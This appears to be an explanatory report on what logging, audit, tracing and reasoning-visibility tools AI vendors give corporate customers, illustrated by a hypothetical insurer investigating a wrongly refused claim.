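# Transparency tools for corporate users of AI: what monitoring and audit access they get

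## Who can see what when a company uses another company's AI?

Most companies that use artificial intelligence pay for access to a model that another company trained, often through a third company that hosts the model or builds it into software. Those suppliers hold much of the information about how the system behaves, when it changes and how often it goes wrong. Transparency tools give the paying company access to some of that information. They include usage records, summaries of a model's reasoning, change notices, published test results and contractual rights to inspect the supplier.

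Many businesses now use another company's AI. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, reports that 25.0% of US establishments use AI, based on a Census Bureau survey. The software developer Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, calculated from the same survey that about 40% of firms with 250 or more employees used AI in October. The survey covers AI of any kind, so these figures also include firms that built their own.

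### From developer to customer

The company that trains a model is its developer. A cloud host may run the model on its own computers and sell access to it, and an application maker may build it into a product such as a coding tool or an office suite. The customer is the organisation that uses the model or product in its work. EU law calls the customer the deployer and gives it its own duties. The end user is the person who types the question. The vendor is whichever of these companies sells the service to the customer.

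*Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) describes the AI supply chain as a network of organisations, in which upstream companies supply what downstream ones need for their AI work. It uses "network" rather than "chain" because one company often fills several roles. OpenAI, for example, does research, sells models and runs a chatbot. The map covers about 9,700 organisations, but it is based on public documents, which leave out private deals, so a customer may not find its suppliers' suppliers there.

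Vendors do not always name the other companies behind a product. In March 2026 Cursor, which makes a coding tool, launched Composer 2 without mentioning which model it was built on. Users spotted references to Kimi, a family of models from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and pressed for an explanation. Cursor then confirmed it had built on Kimi K2.5, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026). In a statement that Willison (2026) reposted, Moonshot added that Cursor accessed the model through a hosting company, Fireworks AI. At launch, then, customers knew the name of only one of the three companies behind Composer 2. Even if they had known the others, Moonshot's test results for Kimi would have been of limited use, because Cursor said about three quarters of the computing behind the final model went into its own further training.

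Neumann and Singh (2026) point out in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* that each company in such a chain typically sees and controls only the parts it manages, and usually nobody sees all of them. They imagine an employee telling a company's staff support chatbot that they feel overwhelmed. A database adds the employee's recent messages about deadlines and late nights, a classifier from an outside firm labels the case a mental health crisis, and a language model writes a reply suited to a crisis. A moment of stress can lead to a formal report in this way even if every component works as intended. Someone who read only the model's logs would see a sensible response to a crisis.

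*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) gives three reasons why a regulated company may not know of a risk that arose further up the supply chain. The supplier may withhold what it knows, most likely for commercial confidentiality. The supplier may not know of the risk either. Or the risk may come from the way several suppliers' parts interact, and appear only once the customer uses the system. Better disclosure would address secrecy, but not risks that no supplier has noticed, so the customer has to do its own testing for those.

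### Four ways to obtain a model

How much a customer can see depends first of all on how it gets the model.

| Route | Who runs the model | Who holds the records | Who can change the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace product | The vendor, usually the developer | The vendor; the customer retrieves copies | The vendor; the customer controls some settings |
| API | The developer or a cloud host | The customer, if its software saves them; the developer or host may keep copies for a time | The customer, for its own software and choice of model; the developer, for the models on offer |
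| Feature inside other software | The application maker, or companies it hires | Mainly the application maker | The application maker, including its choice of developer |
| Downloaded open-weight model | The customer | The customer | The customer |

When a company buys seats in a workspace product such as ChatGPT Enterprise or Claude Enterprise, its staff use a ready-made assistant in the vendor's application. The vendor stores their conversations on its servers, and the company sees what the vendor's administrative tools return, which can be extensive. According to Anthropic's *Compliance API* documentation of 10 November 2026, a Claude Enterprise customer can retrieve chats, files and transcripts of work sessions. But the vendor also controls the harness (the software, instructions and settings around the model) and can change it without changing the model.

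An API, or application programming interface, lets the customer's own software send requests to a model and receive the answers. Both pass through the customer's software, so the customer can and should save them. Anthropic's Compliance API returns content only from Claude Enterprise and its associated apps. A company with a standalone API account gets an activity log of who did what and when, but not the text of prompts and answers.

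Many companies reach an API through a cloud host, and there the name on the invoice is a poor guide to who handles the text. Anthropic's Claude models are available under three different arrangements:

- On Amazon Bedrock, AWS (Amazon's cloud business) runs the model. AWS copies the developer's software into accounts that the developer cannot enter, so the developer sees neither the logs nor the customers' prompts and answers, according to AWS's *Data protection* page of April 2026.
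- Claude Platform on AWS also arrives on an Amazon bill, but Anthropic runs it and processes the prompts, while AWS handles billing and identity data. Anthropic's *Claude Platform on AWS* page of 13 November 2026 directs customers who need AWS to be the only processor of their data to Bedrock.
- In Microsoft Foundry, the customer pays through Microsoft, and Anthropic runs the service even where it sits on Microsoft's Azure computers. In that Azure-hosted version, any prompts and answers that Anthropic retains stay on Azure, including those its safety systems flag for review, according to Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry* page of 26 November 2026. Foundry does not support the Compliance API, and customers use Azure's logging tools instead.

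A host may also keep text that the customer cannot retrieve. One of Bedrock's interfaces lets a customer switch off storage of an exchange, but with some models AWS may still keep the exchange for safety review, and the customer cannot retrieve that copy through the same interface. AWS's *Data retention* page of 23 November 2026 lists zero data retention, under which AWS keeps no prompts or answers, as the setting for customers who need a guarantee. Customers who choose this setting cannot use Claude Fable 5, 5.1 or 5.2 without special approval, because Anthropic requires that human review be possible for those models. AWS therefore keeps prompts and answers from these models for up to 30 days and may read them, but does not pass them to Anthropic.

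A company may also get AI as a feature of software it already has. The software's maker then chooses the AI developer, and may choose several. Microsoft explained in June 2026 that the research agent in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in its office programs, can draft a report with one model and improve it with a second. The choice of developer can also change without any action by the customer. Microsoft's instructions for administrators, as they stood in June 2026, set 7 January 2026 as the date for turning on Anthropic's models by default for most commercial customers. The default stayed off in the EU, the United Kingdom and the countries of the European Free Trade Association, and administrators can reverse either setting. Since June 2026, OpenAI's own infrastructure can handle some Copilot requests that would otherwise go to Microsoft's, according to Berry (2026), who writes for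 the advisory firm Directions on Microsoft.

Customers can follow such changes through Microsoft's public list of subprocessors, the outside companies that handle customer data on its behalf, but the list does not show which model wrote a particular paragraph. Copilot shows users an indicator when a Claude model is in use, but this helps the person at the screen more than someone investigating months later. In December 2025, Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft to Enable Anthropic Models by Default* (2025) criticised the lack of audit detail for Anthropic's models in the research agent.

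A company is in the strongest position when it downloads an open-weight model, whose trained parameters the developer has published, and runs it on its own machines. It holds all the records, and the model changes only when the company replaces it. *Identifying the Supply Chain of AI for Trustworthiness and Risk Management* (2025) describes such a company as its own infrastructure host, although an outside firm may install the system and several more may supply its parts. Even with the weights, the company cannot see everything the developer did in training and testing. Neumann and Singh add that the software around an open model can stay opaque to the people who depend on it. A company that rents an open-weight model from a host, as Cursor did from Fireworks AI, is in the same position as other API customers, and the host may keep its own logs.

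### A wrongly refused claim

An imaginary insurer uses two of these routes. Its staff use a workspace product to summarise files and draft letters. Its engineers have built a claims-sorting agent, a program that calls a model through an API, reads each claim alongside the policy and any reports, and marks it for payment, refusal or a human decision. The agent marks a storm-damage claim for refusal. A claims handler asks the workspace assistant for a summary of the file, reads the summary and signs the refusal letter. The policyholder complains, and it turns out that the policy covered the damage.

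The insurer's risk officer now has six questions to answer, and each needs a different kind of visibility:

1. Use: what did the agent receive, what did it look up and what did it answer? What did the handler ask the assistant, and what came back?
2. Reasoning: why did the agent choose refusal? It may have misread the policy, missed a document or followed a badly written instruction.
3. Changes: had the model, the vendor's product or the insurer's own instructions changed since the insurer last tested the agent?
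4. Failure rates: how often does the agent refuse valid claims, and how many other policyholders have received such a letter?
5. The vendor's handling of data: which companies received the policyholder's details, how long do they keep them, and who can read them?
6. The vendor's own tests: had the developer tested the model for this sort of error, and what did it find?

Answering one of these questions rarely answers another. A complete record of use would show the officer the wrong decision but not the reason for it. A good explanation of this claim would not show whether the agent gets one valid claim in ten thousand wrong or one in twenty. The developer's test results cover only the model, but the refusal also resulted from the insurer's instructions, its policy database and a handler who trusted a summary.

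Advice to companies sometimes mixes records they can keep themselves with information they need from the developer. TechTarget's *What CISOs need to know about AI audit logs*, a guide for heads of information security, says a log should record the user or agent, the model version, the time, the input, the output, tool calls and errors, among other things. The insurer's engineers could save all of these for the claims agent. The guide also lists how the model reached its decision and, at the level of the model, its training data. For those, the insurer depends on what the developer is willing to show.

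Logging means recording events as they happen. Monitoring means watching those records, or the live system, for signs of trouble. Evaluation means testing a system on a defined set of tasks with a stated way of scoring. An audit examines whether the system and its operators meet a stated standard, and is usually done by someone independent of the people who run the system. An insurer that only logs may have a perfect record of several hundred wrong refusals that nobody has looked at. Audits are less effective when auditors can't see the records. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that external auditors have exposed discriminatory results in AI systems already in use, but typically worked with little view of internal processes and logs.

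The officer's first question about the claims agent may be impossible to answer if the engineers did not save the agent's requests and answers at the time. The officer can run the claim through the agent again, but the model or the instructions may have changed since, and even an unchanged model can give a different answer to the same file.

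## What records of use can a company collect?

To reconstruct how an AI assistant was used in a refused claim, an insurer's risk officer needs two kinds of record. An activity log shows, for example, that a claims handler opened a chat at 10:14 and uploaded a file. A content record holds the text of the handler's question, the assistant's summary and anything the assistant looked up. Vendors often store the two separately, give different people access to them and delete them on different schedules, so a company may have one without the other.

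### Records from workspace products

Claude Enterprise has an activity log called the Activity Feed. A sample entry in Anthropic's documentation gives the time, the user's email and IP addresses, the browser, the type of event (a new chat) and the chat's identifier. According to the late-2026 version of Anthropic's *Compliance API FAQ*, new events appear within a minute and stay available for six years. Recording begins only when the customer turns on the Compliance API, and Anthropic does not add earlier events. If an insurer turned it on after the policyholder complained, the feed would have no events from the day of the refusal.

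The text comes through separate endpoints, the addresses from which a customer's software requests a particular kind of data. Reading it requires a more powerful key, which only an organisation's owners can create. One group of endpoints returns chats and files. A second group returns transcripts of work sessions and was released on 11 August 2026, according to Hyrax's *Anthropic's Compliance API Logs Claude Code Sessions, Half a Story* (2026). Anthropic's *Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code* announced this second group for the coding agent Claude Code and for Cowork, an agent for office tasks. By late 2026 it also covered Claude's add-ins for Microsoft's and Google's office programs, with the Google part still in beta.

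Anthropic's *Retrieve session transcripts* includes an example transcript. A user asks Claude to fix a failing software test, Claude calls a tool that reads the test file, the tool returns the file's text, and Claude replies that it has corrected an out-of-date timestamp. Each of Claude's turns is labeled with the model that produced it. A transcript of a Cowork session where the handler asked for a summary would look much the same, with the claim file in place of the test file.

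By default, however, the service cuts each tool input and each piece of text that a tool returns to 10,000 bytes, or roughly 1,600 words of English. Insurance policies often run longer, so the clause that covers storm damage might be missing. The service flags every block it cuts, and a reviewer can request a limit about a hundred times higher. Even then, images and PDFs appear only as placeholders, and Anthropic leaves the model's reasoning text out of every transcript.

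Some activity never reaches the transcripts at all:

- Claude Code sessions that run in the cloud instead of on the user's machine.
- Claude Code sessions that go through Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud or Microsoft Foundry, or that use an API key from Anthropic's developer console.
- Sessions on users' machines under zero data retention.
- Anything on the user's device that the session does not send to Anthropic, such as a local file that Claude never read.

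Because of the last exclusion, a transcript shows what someone asked Claude to do and what Claude returned, which may differ from what happened on the computer. Hyrax adds that a transcript cannot confirm whether anyone had properly authorised the agent to access the systems it used.

The activity feed can also outlast the text it refers to. Anthropic keeps chats indefinitely unless the customer sets a shorter period, but a user can delete a chat at any time. The Compliance API then still shows that the chat existed and when it was deleted, but not what it said. If the claims handler deleted the chat with the faulty summary, the officer could prove only that it took place, unless the insurer had already exported a copy. Transcripts of sessions on users' machines last six years by default, or for the period the customer has set for conversations. For customers with Anthropic's settings for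 US health data, the period is at most 30 days.

OpenAI's equivalent for ChatGPT Enterprise keeps logs for a much shorter time. OpenAI's *Compliance API documentation* describes logs that last 30 days and are append-only, meaning that OpenAI adds entries but does not alter old ones. A customer who wants to keep them longer has to download them continuously. OpenAI (2025) published a script that requests a list of the log files for one type of event, downloads each file, and notes the end time so that the next request can start there. The event types include sign-ins, administrators' changes, use of the coding agent Codex, and conversation messages.

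Section's *OpenAI Compliance API Connector*, the setup guide for a product that collects these logs, warns customers about extended outages because logs more than 30 days old are gone when the collector restarts. Complaints about insurance letters can easily take longer than that to arrive. If the policyholder complained after six weeks and the insurer had downloaded nothing, the log of the handler's question would no longer exist, though the chat might still be in the handler's account.

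Only a workspace owner can grant access to the messages, according to OpenAI's *Managing Admin keys in Admin Console*, while ordinary administrators can grant access to some other individual categories, such as sign-in records. An owner's new key may have every permission and no expiry date by default. The insurer should limit the permissions and set an expiry date before it gives the key to an outside firm's log collector.

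These interfaces also change. On 5 March 2026 OpenAI released a new system for conversation logs, and on 5 June it removed the old route. Any collector still using the old route stopped receiving conversations that day. Relativity, a tool for legal searches, is the only outside product that OpenAI's documentation names as supporting the new message logs. Section's guide, updated in July 2026 or later, also describes pulling conversation logs. A company that depends on a connector therefore has to check that messages are still coming in, because sign-in records may keep arriving after conversations stop.

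Microsoft keeps Copilot's activity log and the text of prompts and answers in different systems. The log is part of Purview, Microsoft's compliance software, and records activity automatically if the customer has auditing on. According to Microsoft's documentation, each entry can show the user, the time, the program, the files and emails that Copilot opened, and identifiers for the prompt and the answer. CIAOPS's *Copilot audit logs in Purview* (2026) notes that the entries do not include the wording of either. Topedia's *Auditing Copilot agent changes with Microsoft Purview* reports that audit data is kept for up to 180 days, or 365 with Microsoft's more expensive E5 licence.

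The documented fields also include the model's name, version and publisher. The insurer could use these to identify which developer's model had answered, which it can't do from Microsoft's list of subprocessors. Office 365 for IT Pros complained in December 2025 that audit records contained little detail for Anthropic's models, so a customer should check that its own entries include these fields.

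Microsoft 365 Copilot stores users' prompts and its answers in a hidden folder in each user's mailbox. Neither the user nor an ordinary administrator can open the folder, but compliance staff can search it with eDiscovery tools, which collect electronic evidence for legal cases. *Collecting Microsoft 365 Copilot Data with Microsoft Purview eDiscovery* (Robbins, 2026) lists further kinds of Copilot data, including memories and shared pages. Each kind is stored in a different place and collected in a different way, so an investigator who searches only for prompts and answers may miss them.

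The customer sets how long the text is kept. If its policy keeps messages for a fixed period, a chat that the user deletes stays searchable until the period ends, according to Microsoft's guide to retention for AI applications. In the case of the deleted summary, such a policy would preserve the evidence that Claude Enterprise loses. Even under a one-day deletion policy, Microsoft calculates, a message may remain searchable for up to 16 days.

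### API records leave out the conversation

The claims agent is a harder case because it reaches its model through an API. Anthropic's *Audit Claude Platform activity with the Compliance API* (2026) says that, for API accounts, the Compliance API "does not log inference activities", meaning exchanges with the model. Linking the account to a Claude Enterprise account does not change that. The insurer's feed might show that an engineer created an API key in March, but it would show nothing about the storm-damage claim.

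OpenAI also keeps its audit log separate from requests and responses. According to OpenAI's *Admin and Audit Logs API for the API Platform*, the log covers keys, users, projects, failed logins and settings, and exists only if the customer has enabled it. It has no fixed retention period, and OpenAI does not guarantee to keep it. ChatGPT Enterprise's conversation logs exclude applications built on the OpenAI API, according to Enkrypt AI, which sells monitoring based on those logs.

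OpenAI's API offers a short-lived record outside the company's compliance tools. The Responses API, one of its main interfaces, stores response data for at least 30 days unless the request switches storage off, according to OpenAI's guide to data controls. When a developer asked on the company's forum whether administrators could still read requests with storage off (dev_99230421, in *Does store*), the reply was that such requests do not appear in the platform's logs, although their cost still shows in the usage dashboard. Under zero data retention, OpenAI treats storage as off whatever the request specifies. An engineer using the default settings thus has about a month to look up a strange answer, which is useful for fixing faults but too short for most disputes.

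Whether the Gemini API stores exchanges by default depends on which interface a company's engineers chose. According to Google's *Logs and datasets*, the newer Interactions interface stores them, while the older Generate Content interface does not.

| Vendor and product | Activity log | Text of prompts and answers | Retention and main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Claude Enterprise | Activity Feed | Yes, through separate endpoints | Feed: six years. Chats: indefinite unless the customer or user deletes them. Some coding sessions missing |
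| Anthropic: API | Activity Feed | None through the Compliance API | Six years. Nothing from before activation |
| OpenAI: ChatGPT Enterprise | Compliance logs | Yes, with an owner's permission | 30 days |
| OpenAI: API | Audit log, if enabled | Separate from the audit log. The Responses API stores responses by default | Audit log: no fixed period. Stored responses: at least 30 days |
| Microsoft: 365 Copilot | Purview audit log | In a hidden mailbox folder, through eDiscovery | Log: up to 180 or 365 days. Text: the customer's policy |
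| Google: Gemini API | Request logs in Google AI Studio | Stored by default with one interface and not with the other | No logs for managed agents, which Google runs |

### How a company can record its own API traffic

The simplest way to save the missing text is to have the application write each request and answer to a database, which takes a few lines of code. This works well for one application, but a company with forty may end up with forty different formats, and a few teams may forget to add the code.

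Some cloud hosts can save records of use. On Microsoft's Azure, an option called stored completions records a model's inputs and outputs once the customer enables it, according to an answer by Microsoft's support staff in Microsoft Q&A's *How do I see the logs of my model calls on Azure OpenAI* (2025). A host's log covers only the calls made through that host after logging is switched on.

A company can log its use of several vendors' models through a gateway, a program that sits between its applications and the models and handles all requests. According to CodeNote's *How to Get Audit Logs on Claude Team Plan*, a gateway can capture full prompts and answers, token counts, cost, times and user details. The guide recommends separate monitoring for staff who open Claude in a browser, since their messages bypass the gateway. A gateway also doesn't record database searches made before the model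 call. It records the text that a search added to the prompt, but not necessarily which document the text came from.

Engineers use tracing to follow the whole task. OpenTelemetry, an open standard for tracing, records each step as a span, which contains the step's start, its end and a set of named details. Spans from the same task share an identifier, and each one points to the step that triggered it, so software can put them in order. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* defines a span for a call to a model, and related conventions set common names for the details. According to OpenObserve, the field `gen_ai.request.model` holds the name of the model the application asked for, and `gen_ai.usage.input_tokens` holds the amount of text it sent. With common names, the insurer can search the records of two vendors' models together.

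The field names may still change. Greptime (2026) reported in May that the conventions were still in development, with no public date for a stable version. TrueFoundry recommends adopting them now and keeping track of versions. This seems sensible, because a search written for last year's field names may return no results without showing an error.

Recording the text of prompts and responses is also optional. An earlier version of OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative AI events* allowed software to capture inputs and outputs only if the application had enabled it, partly because of the volume of data and the sensitive information users may type. A team can therefore install tracing correctly and collect months of timings and token counts without recording any prompts.

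Application makers have begun to export traces in the same format. Salesforce's *Export Agentforce Session Tracing Data (Beta)* describes how customers can fetch the steps of a session with a Salesforce agent and load them into their own monitoring software. Anthropic sends Cowork customers a live stream of events covering tool use, errors, cost and whether a person approved each action, according to its *Monitor Claude Cowork activity with OpenTelemetry*. A shared identifier links all the events that follow from one prompt. The stream is available on the Enterprise plan and the cheaper Team plan. In current versions, it includes the text of prompts and answers only if an administrator turns that on, and never for sessions on the web or in the mobile app.

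### Checking a prompt before the model receives it

All of these records are created after someone has sent the prompt. Inference hooks, which *Claude Enterprise Inference Hooks* (Levi, 2026) dates to 5 August 2026, let a company check a prompt before the model receives it. When an employee submits a prompt in Claude Enterprise, Anthropic first sends the conversation to a server run by the company or its security supplier. The server answers "allow" or "deny", by default within five seconds. If it denies the request, the model never receives the prompt and the employee sees a message explaining the block. If a further setting is on, the server also checks most of Claude's tool calls before they run.

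A company could use this to stop policyholders' medical reports from reaching the model, with some exceptions. According to Anthropic's *Inference hooks* documentation, the server receives text extracted from attachments but no images, so a photographed report would get through. The server can only allow or deny a request, so it cannot remove a name and let the rest through. If the server fails or takes too long, Anthropic either blocks all requests, which can halt the whole company's use of Claude, or lets them through unchecked, depending on the customer's settings.

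Anthropic also suggests using hooks to archive conversations as they happen. This archive would apparently lack the last answer in each chat. The hook sends the conversation before the model answers, so an answer reaches the company's server only when the hook sends the whole conversation again with the user's next message. In the insurer's case, the missing answer would be the summary the handler read before signing the letter, and the insurer would still need the Compliance API to retrieve it. Hooks do not apply to API accounts, so the claims agent would need its own check in the gateway or the application.

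### The refused claim as a trace

With all of this, the insurer could follow the claim from its arrival to the letter. The table lists the records to keep at each step and what the officer could not establish without them.

| Step | Details to record | What stays unknown if the step is missing |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The agent opens the claim | Claim number, time, trace identifier, version of the agent's code and instructions | Which instructions applied that day |
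| 2. It looks up the policy | Search terms, document and version found, text returned, any error | Whether it had the right policy |
| 3. It reads the damage report | File name, extracted text, any error | Whether the extraction lost a page |
| 4. It calls the model | Model requested, model that answered, full prompt and answer, token counts, duration | What the model received and answered |
| 5. It marks the claim for refusal | Value written to the claims system, time, any error | Whether the software misread the model's answer |
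| 6. The handler asks the workspace assistant for a summary | User, time, question, files, answer | What the handler knew before signing |
| 7. The handler signs the letter | User, time, final text, any change to the agent's decision | Whether anyone questioned the refusal |

Suppose the fault lay in step 2. The database held two versions of the policy, and the search returned the old one, which excluded storm damage. With a full trace, the officer would see the wrong version number within minutes. If nobody had set up logging for the database search, the officer would have to start from the prompt in step 4, which contains the storm damage exclusion that the model correctly applied. The officer might conclude that the refusal was right, or might spend days looking for a fault in the model.

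Suppose the engineers had instrumented every step but left text capture off. The trace would show a search that succeeded in 0.2 seconds, a successful model call of 6,000 tokens, and an update to the claims system without errors. Monitoring software of this kind detects crashes and delays well, but a wrong answer can arrive without either, so the officer needs the text.

The first five steps share a trace identifier because they run in the insurer's own software. The sixth takes place in the vendor's workspace product, which uses its own identifiers. To connect the two, the officer has to match the handler's user name and the time, and perhaps the claim number if the handler typed it. Security teams do this kind of matching in central log systems. Ziemiecki's *Close AI Monitoring Blind Spots With OpenAI and Anthropic Add-Ons* describes Splunk software that converts records from Claude, OpenAI,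 Gemini, Copilot and self-hosted models into one format. Splunk has a commercial interest because it sells the system that receives these records, but an investigator with five vendors' consoles open will struggle to establish which event came first. Converting the records to a common format doesn't restore what the vendors left out, including the conversation in API workloads.

### When the vendor's log is wrong

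A company that uses a vendor's log depends on the vendor to record activity correctly. In early July 2025 Zack Korman, the chief technology officer of a software start-up, noticed that Microsoft 365 Copilot could read and summarise a file without leaving the usual reference to it in the audit log if the request was phrased in a particular way. Someone could have used Copilot to go through confidential documents without this appearing in the log, and ordinary users could have caused the same gap by accident.

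Korman reported the flaw to Microsoft, which rated it "important" and fixed it on 17 August 2025, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1218*. Five days later, Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) covered the gap and the repair. Microsoft reportedly chose not to notify customers. heise's *AI assistant* also reported that the company had told neither those affected nor the public, and that it had known of the problem for months. Customers learned of it from Korman and the press. A company that missed those reports would have no reason to doubt its log for the period, and might still cite it as proof that nobody had opened a certain file.

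Datadog Security Labs also found that Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents, did not log some administrative actions that Microsoft's documentation listed as logged. The researchers found this by changing settings and then looking for the entries. Any customer can run a similar test, for example by having an employee open a marked file through the assistant every week and raising an alarm if the expected record does not appear. This would detect a collector that has stopped or a log type that has disappeared. It would have detected the Copilot flaw only if the test request used the right phrasing.

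### Staff privacy and the risk of a second store

Full content records also create a serious privacy problem. People tell an assistant things they would not put in a company report, such as when they ask how to word a complaint about a manager or mention an illness while drafting a request for leave. Somantix Ledger's *OpenAI Gives Workspace Admins The Keys To Employee Chats* objects that a work account can feel like a private desk, but the employer can open it. OpenAI's documentation confirms that authorised compliance staff can read messages through the Compliance Platform, even in a chat that an employee has locked with a PIN to keep other people out of it in ChatGPT.

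The records are also valuable to thieves. Anthropic warns that its session transcripts do not mask passwords or personal data. A transcript of an afternoon's work on claims could contain bank details, medical findings and the login for the claims database, and by default it would be kept for six years. Exporting it creates another copy, with its own administrators and security weaknesses. Even without prompts, Cowork's event stream includes email addresses and the paths of connected folders, and its error messages can repeat part of a failed request.

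A company that collects less may also lack records it needs later, because a conversation can't be recorded after it happens. If it chooses zero data retention to keep sensitive text off a vendor's servers, it gives up copies it might have retrieved from there, so it has to keep its own records if it wants any evidence of what was said.

The objection to recording is much weaker for the claims agent than for the staff assistant. The agent has no privacy of its own to protect, and its decisions affect people outside the company who may later demand an explanation. The insurer should keep the agent's full prompts and answers for at least as long as a policyholder can dispute a decision, or longer where the law requires it. Policyholders' data still needs protection, but most of it is already in the claim file, and the insurer can extend the rules for that file to the trace.

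For the staff assistant, an activity log of everyone's use is enough for most purposes, and the company can limit who reads the conversations themselves. OpenAI's separate permission for messages and Microsoft's hidden folder both let a company store conversations without letting every administrator browse them. The insurer could require a named case and a second person's approval before anyone opens a chat, log each access, and tell employees in advance what it keeps and for how long. The officer could then read the chat in which the handler asked about the storm-damage claim without opening the handler's other conversations.

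## Can a company see how the model reached its answer?

A full trace of the refused claim would contain everything the model received and returned, but not the work in between. Many models now write out that work before they answer, restating the task, trying an approach, checking it and sometimes abandoning it. Developers call this text reasoning, thinking or a chain of thought. They measure it in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and vendors charge by the token. In the storm-damage case, the reasoning might include a line such as "section 4 excludes storm damage, so refuse", and the risk officer would then know to check the policy database.

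Customers of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google normally can't read these reasoning tokens. They can ask for a summary, and their software may receive an encrypted copy.

### Summaries and encrypted blocks

Anthropic's guide *Thinking*, as of 25 November 2026, states that "No display setting returns the raw chain of thought." On recent models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2, the reasoning field is empty by default. A customer can instead request a summary, which a different model writes. Each answer also includes the full reasoning as a "signature", an encrypted block that the customer can store but not decrypt. The customer's software sends this block back in later requests so that the model can continue from its earlier reasoning.

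The summary setting is part of each request, so the insurer's engineers would have to turn it on before the agent handled the claim. If they left the default in place, the officer would find an empty field and a signature beside the refusal. Running the claim again with summaries on would produce a summary of new reasoning, which might differ from the original.

Even with summaries on, the log must be read carefully. A missing reasoning block can mean the model answered a simple request without separate reasoning, whereas an empty block means Anthropic withheld the text. Several recent models also write progress updates, which are short notes for the person watching an agent work. With summaries on, these arrive in the same format as summarised reasoning, so a reader can't tell them apart.

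Some customers may once have been able to get the full text. In *The text in Claude Code’s “Extended Thinking” output is not authentic*, a blog post online by July 2026, McCanna describes looking for the reasoning in Claude Code's saved logs and finding a 600-character signature but no text. McCanna read the documentation at the time as requiring an enterprise agreement for the full output. Anthropic's November guide mentions no such exception in its description of the display settings. A company that needs the full text would have to ask Anthropic whether it still makes such agreements. Anthropic's compliance transcripts also omit the reasoning.

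A customer also cannot rely on telling the model to write its reasoning into the answer, because the request may trigger a refusal on six recent models. The insurer could instead have the agent name the policy clause and the facts that support each decision, so that a claims handler can check them against the file.

OpenAI's guide of 22 November 2026, which covers GPT-6.2 Astra, describes a similar arrangement. The API never returns the raw reasoning, and it returns a summary only if the customer requests one. Some customers must first verify their organisation with OpenAI. If a customer has switched off storage or uses zero data retention, the response includes encrypted reasoning, which the customer can send back with the next request. OpenAI discards that reasoning if the customer moves to a less capable model or another organisation, partly to stop competitors from training on it.

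A customer who asks for a summary may still not get one. In *O3 model in API often omits reasoning summary*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, customers complained that the older o3 models often left summaries out. Someone apparently on OpenAI's staff replied that this was expected under certain conditions, particularly when the request gave the model tools to use. By then, OpenAI had improved summaries for its GPT-5 models. The claims agent uses tools, so its engineers should count how many of its requests return a summary.

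According to Google's *Gemini thinking* (May 2026), Gemini 2.5 and Gemini 3 follow the same pattern. The customer gets only the final answer by default, can turn on summaries, and receives an encrypted signature. Limits on the amount of reasoning apply to the full reasoning text, not the summary, according to a June version of the page, so a short summary can still come with a large bill.

| Source of the model | Default | Available on request | Full reasoning |
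|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, recent models (November 2026) | Empty field | Summary by a different model | Encrypted |
| OpenAI (November 2026) | No summary | Summary, for some customers only after verification | Not readable; encrypted copy when storage is off |
| Google, Gemini 2.5 and 3 (May 2026) | Final answer only | Summary, which may be empty | Encrypted |
| Open-weight reasoning model on the company's own machines | Raw text | Any summary the company chooses to make | Readable |

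Open-weight models are the exception because a company can run them on its own machines and read the reasoning they generate. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* (2025) explains that the open-weight gpt-oss models provide the raw text of their reasoning for analysis and safety research, while OpenAI's hosted models do not. It also asks firms that host gpt-oss to return this text unless a request excludes it, so a customer who rents the model may be able to read it too.

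If the insurer used such a model, it could save the reasoning in its trace alongside the prompt and the answer. Its engineers would have to save the reasoning at once, because OpenAI instructs developers to drop old reasoning from the conversation after the final answer. OpenAI also advises against showing the raw reasoning to end users, since it may contain harmful content or reveal the company's instructions to the model. The insurer could let its investigators read it but hide it from claims handlers.

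### Paying for text the customer can't read

Vendors charge for reasoning whether or not the customer can read it. The June 2026 version of OpenAI's guide *Reasoning models* shows a sample response that used 1,186 output tokens, 1,024 of them for reasoning. The customer would pay for all 1,186 but could read only the 162 in the answer.

In Google's sample, 297 of the 468 tokens (63%) are unread reasoning, and the other 171 are the answer. OpenAI includes reasoning in its output figure, while Google lists it separately, so a company comparing the two has to add Google's numbers first. Anthropic charges for the full reasoning even when the reasoning field is empty, and warns that the billed count will not match the text in the response.

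If the model reaches the token limit while still reasoning, the customer receives no answer, but OpenAI charges for the reasoning. OpenAI recommends leaving room for at least 25,000 tokens when a customer starts experimenting.

The reasoning count is useful for managing costs. If the claims agent used 2,000 reasoning tokens per claim in May and 6,000 in June, the insurer would have good reason to ask why. But the count is sometimes missing. In *Batch Prediction*, a post on Google's forum, a customer reported that one Gemini model left it out of batch jobs, although signatures showed that the model had reasoned. The customer said that without the count it was impossible to stop a job at a set budget.

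The token count still comes from the vendor, which has a financial interest in it. *Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills* (2025) distinguishes two ways to inflate it. A dishonest vendor could report more tokens than the model produced, or it could pad the reasoning with filler that costs little to generate, so that the count is accurate but the charge is unjustified. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (2025) describes another method, which works even on visible text. A model might produce "Morocco" as one token, but the vendor could report three ("Mor", "oc" and "co") and charge more, because the price is per token. These papers show that vendors have the means and a motive to overcharge, but they don't show that OpenAI, Anthropic or Google does so.

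### How an outsider could check the count

Researchers have proposed several checks, most of which need the vendor's help. *CoIn* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which the vendor turns each hidden token into a numerical fingerprint, combines all the fingerprints into one short code, and gives that code to a trusted auditor. If a customer doubts a bill, the auditor asks for a small sample of fingerprints and checks that they fit the code. The vendor can't change the list of fingerprints afterwards without changing the code. To catch filler, small neural networks then estimate whether the sampled tokens belong with the text around them and whether that text is related to the answer.

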